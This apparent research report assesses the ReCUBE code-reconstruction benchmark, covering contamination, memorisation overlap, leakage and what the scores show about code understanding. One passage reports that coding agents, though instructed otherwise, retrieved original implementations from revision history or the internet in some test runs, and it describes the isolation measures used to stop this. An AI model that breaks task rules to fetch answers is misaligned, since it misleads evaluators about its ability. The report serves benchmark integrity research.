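Developers publish cutoffs for many of their models. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic gives the same month for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the dates for older Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026. Google lists January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, and NVIDIA lists the same month for Google's open model Gemma 4.

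| Cutoff | Models | Does the filter still work? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 31B | Yes, on paper |
| July or August 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Only for code published later |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | No |
| March or April 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No |

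GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to have an earlier cutoff than GPT-6 Astra, so the filter probably fails for that model too. Hong and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2026, so training data from after that month could also include the benchmark's own files.

These dates are less exact than they look. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", although both are January 2026. When the two differ, the training data cutoff matters for contamination, because a model might memorise a file from a period it otherwise knows little about.

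A late training cutoff shows only that a model could have seen a project. ReCUBE's popularity rules make it more likely that the model did, because every project is public and has at least 1,000 forks. Forks are copies, and models memorise repeated text more easily. Developers can reduce this memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A new repository can also contain old code, because a team may move an existing project into it or paste in a component that someone else published years earlier. ReCUBE's DeepSeek-OCR project uses the image encoders CLIP and SAM, and its VibeVoice project uses a DPM solver, a method for generating data in fewer steps. All three designs predate 2025. The teams may have written their own versions, but developers often adapt published code for such parts. Hong and colleagues could check for copied code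 by searching older repositories for long passages that match ReCUBE's target files.

A researcher could test for contamination by comparing a model's scores on projects published before and after its training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has training data up to August 2025. If it scored higher on projects published before then, it might have memorized them, or those projects might be easier. GPT-5 would help separate the two explanations because its training data ended before any of the projects appeared. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the earlier projects and GPT-5 didn't, that would suggest memorization. With only 20 repositories, though, the gap would have to be large to stand out from chance.

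### Measuring overlap with the original

Another approach is to look for remembered passages in the code that a model writes. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 models on 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. In each task, an agent gets an empty folder and a written specification of a real GitHub project, and has to build a complete program that passes hidden tests. The original projects have a median of 7,360 lines of code. The agents had no network access and no project files, so long passages identical to the original probably came from training.

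Ding and colleagues split both programs into tokens, which here are units of code such as names and symbols. They then take every run of 12 tokens in each file, moving along one token at a time:

Overlap = (12-token runs in the model's code that also occur in the original) ÷ (all 12-token runs in the model's code)

The following two lines from the original `load_settings` show how this works:

```python
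name, equals, value = line.partition("=")
name = name.strip()
```

The first line has 12 tokens, counting each comma, bracket and full stop, and the second has seven. Together they contain eight overlapping runs of 12. Here is how three versions would score against the original lines:

| The model's version | Matching runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| `equals` renamed `found` | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
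| `name` renamed `key` throughout | 0 of 8 | 0% |

Renaming `name` doesn't change what the code does, but it removes all the overlap because every run of 12 tokens includes that name.

The real results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
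| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 11.09% to 33.34% | 0 | 0 |

Some overlap is possible without memorization, because certain problems have standard solutions and some programs need the same fixed tables of numbers. These similarities are unlikely to explain the highest figures, since the eight other models worked from the same specifications. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the tasks, and its overlap never exceeded 14.35%.

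A model's training cutoff doesn't reliably predict how much code it reproduces. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a later cutoff than Claude Fable 5, but its highest overlap was only 30.50%. The cutoff can show that a project is too new for a model to remember, but not that the model remembers an older one.

Low overlap does not rule out memory either. A model might remember how a program works and write it with different names or in a different order. The measure also divides by the amount of code the model wrote, so a model that writes only 1,000 remembered lines of a 7,000-line project can score 100%. One that reproduces the whole project and adds twice as much new code would score about 33%.

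### Overlap and success

High overlap did not guarantee success. For each of the three Claude models, Ding and colleagues compared the success rate on tasks where the model's code overlapped the original by more than 50% with the rate on its other tasks. The high-overlap rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore failed roughly a third of the tasks on which most of its code matched the original.

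This is weak evidence about how much memory helps. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, each difference has a standard error of about ten points. The comparison is also between different projects, so if the remembered ones were harder, memory might have raised the success rate a great deal without producing a visible gap.

The result may not hold for masked files, because a single file is much easier to recall in full than a program of several thousand lines, which can fail if the model misremembers one part. On ReCUBE, a model that recalls the original file exactly will pass every test, because Hong and colleagues checked the tests against that file.

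The overlap measure would still be useful on ReCUBE if researchers first excluded the signatures and docstrings, which every model receives and copies into its answer. The overlap of GPT-5's answers could then serve as a baseline for how much of the original a model reproduces without having seen it. A newer model with far higher overlap on the same files would probably have memorized them or, if it worked as an agent, copied them from somewhere.

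### When agents can reach the original

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents look up the answer. They used SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which an agent restores a masked feature of a real Python project from a description. Tests then check whether the feature works and is secure. The researchers ran 26 combinations of agent program and model in environments that still had the project's revision history and internet access. The instructions prohibited retrieving the original implementation.

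The agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, or roughly 830. For one model, the rate reached 40%.

To find these runs, a program flagged about a quarter of all runs as suspicious. A language model then read each flagged run and judged whether the agent had obtained the original code. Reading the project's current files or its visible tests did not count. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because nobody examined the unflagged runs.

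Some of those agents could have written the feature themselves, so the 16% does not measure how much the scores rose. But on a test of context use, a correct solution from such a run is not evidence that the agent understood the surrounding code.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues deleted the entire revision history. In early trials they had hidden only the revisions that contained the answer, but agents made use of the rest. They also blocked downloads while the agent worked and removed leftover copies of the code from the environment. Such copies are easy to overlook. A builder usually sets up an environment with the complete project, so that everything installs properly, and masks the code afterwards, but files created during the set-up can still contain the original.

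Wang and colleagues compared the original text of every masked file with every file in the environment to catch copies that nobody had thought of. After removing a copy, they reran the tests and excluded the task if the tests could not run without it.

Wang and colleagues grade the agent's work in a separate, fresh environment. They add the security tests only then, so the agent cannot read them while it works, and they discard any changes the agent made to files that the tests use. Ding and colleagues also grade in a fresh container, partly so that a program cannot pass because of temporary files left over from its development.

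Hong and colleagues turned off built-in tools such as web search for ReCUBE. They say this prevents contamination, but in this report's terms it guards against leakage. The safeguard is only partial for an agent with a shell, which can reach the internet without a search tool unless the benchmark's builder cuts the container's connection.

ReCUBE's scores suggest that leakage was not common in its original experiments. If the agents had often found the original files, they should have scored much higher than the same models given a single prompt, but agents with only the shell scored about the same. More capable agents might find copies that these missed, so anyone testing newer models on ReCUBE should first search its containers the way Wang and colleagues did.

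### Comparing the defences

A benchmark needs protection against both memory and leakage, and most defences help with only one of them.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh repositories | Memory of code published after a model's cutoff | Older code in new projects, and leakage | New tasks for each generation of models |
| Private repositories | Most memory, and copies on the internet | Copies in the test environment | Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the experiment |
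| Rewritten code | Word-for-word recall | Memory of the general design, and copies of the rewritten version | Every related file and test has to change consistently |
| Clean environments with separate grading | Leakage | Memory | Every task needs checking, and some are lost |

Fresh repositories are the simplest defence, but a task with a recent date can still contain old code. Wang and colleagues reserved 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks for testing, and 69 of them involve security flaws that developers fixed in 2026. Much of the code around those fixes may be years older, so a model could reproduce most of the feature from its training data. Replacing the tasks regularly also makes it harder to compare a new model's score with an old one's, because the new tasks may be easier or harder.

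Keeping code off the public internet doesn't guarantee that it stays out of training data. According to Anthropic, the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included private datasets and may include data that users explicitly permitted the company to use. Testing a model through its developer's service also sends the code to that developer, so a benchmark builder would need an agreement that the developer will not train on it.

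Rewriting is more effective against remembered solutions when it changes the code's behaviour. If a builder reverses the order of the two results from `load_settings`, for example, the remembered version fails. If the builder only renames variables, the remembered solution needs the same small changes, but its logic is still correct.

A clean environment without internet access is also less realistic, because programmers normally look things up online. Ding and colleagues made it easier for the agents to work offline by installing everything a task required in advance.

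The most obvious update to ReCUBE would be to move its date filter to June 2026, the latest cutoff in the table above. This would leave very few projects, since hardly any repository gains the required 10,000 stars within six months. Hong and colleagues could lower the star threshold. Doing so would let in more kinds of software, and less popular projects have fewer copies online for later models to learn from. The researchers would then need another way to judge code quality, such as reading the code.

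## Reconstruction scores and code understanding

Hong and colleagues hope that ReCUBE will encourage the development of models that understand how the parts of a real project depend on each other. Even if the tests were perfect and the model had not memorized the answers, a high score would be evidence of understanding only if rebuilding the file required understanding the project, and whether it does depends on what "understanding" means.

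### Four abilities

Researchers who study human programmers have no standard way to measure understanding either. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) reviewed 95 experiments and found that the designs varied hugely and that there was little basic research on whether the results are comparable. The term "code understanding" is used just as loosely for language models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a repository-building benchmark as a test of code understanding. In *RepoProbe* (2026), by contrast, an agent answers developers' questions about an existing project without changing it.

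It is easier to discuss specific abilities that a test can measure. Here are four, with a question about the invented `load_settings` function for each:

| Ability | Example | Does rebuilding a file test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what code does | What does the function return for a file with the lines `theme=dark` and `hello`? | Indirectly, because the model has to work out what the surrounding code does |
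| Explaining why it is built that way | Why does a repeated setting stop the program, when a missing equals sign only causes a warning? | Hardly, because a model can reproduce a design without knowing the reason for it |
| Finding what a change would affect | Which files break if the function returns its two results in the opposite order? | Partly, because the callers are useful evidence, but the model need not find them all |
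| Writing code that fits | Write the function so that `app.py` works | Directly |

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for how well a measure covers the different parts of a concept. By that standard, ReCUBE is a reasonable test of whether a model can write code that fits the rest of the repository, but a poor test of code understanding as a whole.

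### What a pass or a failure shows

A model can pass by following a familiar pattern, with little regard to how the project uses the code. It can also interpret the project correctly and still fail because of a misspelled import, an error message it could not have inferred, or a limit on answer length. The strict pass rate counts such a failure the same as one by a model that did not use the code that calls the masked file.

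A benchmark builder could separate some of these cases by also asking the model a short question about each task, such as what `app.py` expects `load_settings` to return. If the model answers correctly but its code fails, the problem is probably in how it wrote the code or in the test. If it answers wrongly but its code passes, it probably relied on a familiar pattern. The question should go in a separate conversation, because asking it before the task would point the model to the caller.

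### Predicting what code does

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models follow code, without asking them to write any. It takes tests from 14 Python projects, hides the value that each test expects, and asks the model to supply it. One test creates a grid of surface temperatures with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, then checks the grid's shape. The answer is `(90, 180, 1)`, and a model has to follow the code through several definitions to find the final 1.

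In the main condition for these 858 questions, the prompt contained only files that had run during the test, so the model did not have to search for them. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 69.1% correctly on its first attempt. The seven models tested are old now, but the result shows that a model can have the right files and still misjudge what the code in them does.

Some answers were marked wrong even though the model had interpreted the code correctly. In one case, the code returned the text `'abc'`, and the model gave the right text without the quotation marks, so its answer did not match. Mistakes of this general kind made up 35.3% of Qwen-2.5-14B's errors. Tests of understanding that avoid code generation can therefore also produce misleading failures.

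To check for memorization, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tests with new inputs and then ran them to get the new answers. The project code stayed the same. They tried both versions with the exact files and with files that BM25 had retrieved:

| Model | Exact files, original | Exact files, rewritten | Retrieved files, original | Retrieved files, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
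| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% |

With the exact files, every model did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memory, which is plausible because the original tests are public. But the rewriting also made the tests more complex by design, with unusual inputs and different types of data, so the scores may have dropped because the tests were harder.

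The results with retrieved files favour the second explanation, that the calculation became harder. If the models were relying on remembered answers, the drop should have been at least as large when some of the right files were missing. But it shrank to 2.5 points or less, and one model improved slightly. A harder calculation would matter most when the model has the code it needs to do it. New inputs of equal difficulty, such as one ordinary number in place of another, would test memory better.

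The third ability, finding what a change would affect, requires knowing which code depends on which. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models a test and a set of files and asking which files ran. When every file in the prompt was relevant, 95.2% of the files that DeepSeek-R1 named were correct, but it named only 35.7% of the files that had run. Wang and colleagues believe that models spot direct imports and miss files further down the chain. However, the 35.7% figure may understate the model's ability, because the paper says in one place that the set included every file that ran and in another that it included only some of them. If it included only some, even a model that made no mistakes could have missed files.

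### Explaining code without its documentation

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain code from ten well-known Python projects, including Django and scikit-learn. The questions cover what the code contains, why it works as it does, where a feature is and how it operates. One question about Django is "Why does the ORM use lazy evaluation for querysets?" (lazy evaluation here means waiting to fetch data from a database until a program needs it).

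The researchers ran each question under three conditions. In the first, the model had no access to the repository. In the second, it could search the repository, but without any docstrings, comments or documentation files. In the third, it had everything. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for four models:

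| What the model could read | 528 questions that the code can answer | 100 questions that need documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.629 |
| Code only | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Code and documentation | 0.864 | 0.931 |

On the first set of questions, reading the code raised the average by 0.357, and adding the documentation made almost no further difference. Documentation helped so little partly because Zhang and colleagues removed from the reference answers claims that a reader could not verify from the code. The large effect of the code shows that these models can explain undocumented code well when they can read it.

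The no-repository condition also distinguishes models that score almost the same with the repository. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.892 and 0.891 with it, but 0.442 and 0.560 without it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore gained more from reading the repository. ReCUBE has no such control, so its scores cannot show whether models differ in how much they gain from context.

"Why" questions had the highest average without the repository (0.536) and the lowest with code alone (0.837). A reader can recover the answers to even these questions from the code, but not the reasons for many real design decisions. For example, no file in the invented project records why its author treated a repeated setting as an error.

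Zhang and colleagues used a single model to grade the answers and did not compare its grades with human ones. An automatic check found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the reference answers. Answers written without the repository lose marks for failing to name specific files and functions, but the gain from reading code hardly changes when the researchers leave specificity out of the grading.

These results suggest that missing documentation in the surrounding files is not a serious obstacle for recent models. They don't show that a model can rebuild an undocumented file, because a model can read the code of `load_settings` when explaining it but has to infer that code when rebuilding it.

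### Remembered answers to programming questions

A model can also give a good explanation from memory. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. They tested two models from 2024 on 482 of these questions, at first without access to the projects. Language models then rated each response from 1 to 10 against the answer the questioner had accepted.

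Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both did worse on questions posted after their training cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 6.59 to 5.44 and GPT-4o's from 6.97 to 5.97, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Some responses to the older questions repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that much of the models' apparent success came from memorized answers.

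The drop is good evidence that training data helped, but it doesn't show that the models had memorized specific answers. Newer questions may concern newer versions of the software, which an older model's training data would cover less well. Similar wording can also be a coincidence. One near-copy is the advice to replace Java's `int` type with `Integer`, which many programmers would suggest for the same problem.

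Access to the projects' code helped only a little. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet two search tools raised its average score from 6.59 to 7.00 on the older questions and from 5.44 to 5.68 on the newer ones. In a separate comparison, it scored 6.11 when told to rely only on what it found with the tools and 6.95 when it could also use its own knowledge. The code alone was therefore a poor substitute for what the model already knew, although some questions did not require reading the project.

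Public discussion of a popular project could similarly help a model on a masked-file task by teaching it how the project's functions behave, even if it never memorized a file.

### Making both sides of a connection fit

Rebuilding a file tests integration in only one direction, because every caller is already finished and correct. Real changes often require editing both the caller and the code it calls. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 such changes, each involving at least two repositories. One concerns oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which passes web traffic between programs. When a login session was renewed, several cookies ended up in a single header, and the login failed. The fix required oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately.

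Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each combination of old and new repository versions to confirm that every change was necessary. Two repositories give four combinations, and the tests had to pass when both were new and fail on the other three.

Five recent models attempted the tasks using mini-SWE-agent. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 58.48%, and the others solved between 43.86% and 52.63%. The most common cause of failure was inconsistency between the repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or data formats. It accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures. No whole number of the model's 71 failed tasks equals 44.2%, so the researchers probably classified only some of them.

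Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that recent models fail two-repository tasks more because they get the individual parts wrong than because they struggle to coordinate them. The researchers split the tasks into halves, so that the agent had to change only one repository and could read the other. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.55% of the halves, only 6 points more than its score on full tasks. A model can't solve both halves of a task more often than it solves the average half, so apart from chance variation, having to coordinate two changes lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by at most about 6 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by at most about 9.

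Most of the difficulty therefore remained even when one side was already fixed. This setup is much closer to ReCUBE, where a model must write one piece of code that fits the code around it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed more than a third of the halves, so this is still hard for a recent model. Chen and colleagues report causes only for the full tasks, so some of these failures may have been ordinary coding errors.

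Agents can also fail to coordinate changes across repositories, which a masked file can't test. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from RepoReasoner's) gave agents 120 tasks that each span several repositories. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved at least one repository in 83.33% of the tasks but completed only 42.50% of them. In 59.42% of its failures, it had made substantial changes to every repository that needed them.

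One of these failures involved two programs from Sentry, a company that makes tools for tracking software errors. The agent had to pass structured information about an error from one program to the other. It made both programs use only the error's name, as plain text, and wrote tests that did the same. The tests passed because they contained the same mistake as the programs. In ReCUBE, the model doesn't control the calling code, so a wrong assumption is more likely to conflict with it. A high score there doesn't show that a model would detect its mistake when it also writes the calling code.

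### Do the scores predict other work?

Hong and colleagues don't compare ReCUBE scores with results on other tasks, such as fixing bugs or reviewing changes, and no published study appears to do so for any masked-file benchmark. A team choosing a coding model therefore can't assume that the one with the best ReCUBE score would be the best for its own work.

Shibaev and colleagues use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and the broad claims that people base on it. They also suggest checking whether models with higher scores on a benchmark do worse on other tasks. If they do, the benchmark is a weak predictor of those tasks.

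Rankings can change even between closely related kinds of work. These are the success rates for three of the agents in WideSWE, with 60 tasks of each kind:

| Agent | Fixing bugs | Adding features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 41.67% | 43.33% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in Claude Code | 48.33% | 26.67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code | 21.67% | 0.00% |

Qwen 3.8 Max's lead on bug fixes is small enough to be due to chance, but its drop on adding features is much larger. A team that chose the model for its bug-fixing score might be disappointed when they used it to add a feature.

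A plausible measure of context use can also fail to predict success. Mohammadi and colleagues developed a score, based on the files an agent reads, that was meant to reflect whether the code the agent needed was still in its context. They tested it on 122 runs from SWE-bench Verified. When they compared successful runs with failed ones in pairs, the successful run had the higher score about 49% of the time, no better than chance. An earlier version had seemed to predict success very well, but only because it included information about the outcome. Their score did not measure reconstruction, so ReCUBE might do better, but that would need testing.

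Eight models would be too few for a precise test. If their ReCUBE and bug-fixing scores correlated at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. Even a strong correlation might only show that more capable models do better at everything. A more useful study would take many models that score similarly in a control without the repository, and check whether those that improve more when given it also fix more bugs. This would test whether the benchmark measures anything beyond general coding skill.

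### The missing human baseline

No one appears to have published results for people attempting a masked-file task like ReCUBE's. *Repo0* (2026), which covers the generation of whole repositories, reports "Human Developer" results, but these are the scores of the original projects. Those projects pass between 94.12% and 96.34% of the tests, which helps check the tests but doesn't measure how well a person could do the task.

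*JavaBench* (2024) comes closer because it uses entry-level projects designed to assess students, so models can be compared with people. But student exercises are much smaller and simpler than the projects in ReCUBE, so students' results would be weak evidence of how well a professional could restore a file in openai-agents.

Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether GPT-5's 37.57% is a poor result. If experienced programmers with the same files passed 95% of the tasks, the model would have missed a lot that is clear from the project. If they passed 45%, most of its failures would probably come from missing information or faulty tests. Hong and colleagues conclude that using repository context is still very hard for leading models. The scores show that the task was hard for the models they tested, but not how much of the difficulty comes from a failure to use context. Without human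 scores for comparison, a score of 80% by a newer model would not show that it understands code as well as a person does.

A useful human baseline would need programmers who had never seen the project, because its own developers might remember the file, which would contaminate the results. The programmers should have the same materials as the model and enough time to read them, and the researchers should report how long the programmers took. About 50 randomly chosen files would give a margin of error of roughly 14 points, small enough to distinguish 45% from 95%. The programmers could also note which line of the project they based each decision on, which would help identify impossible tasks.
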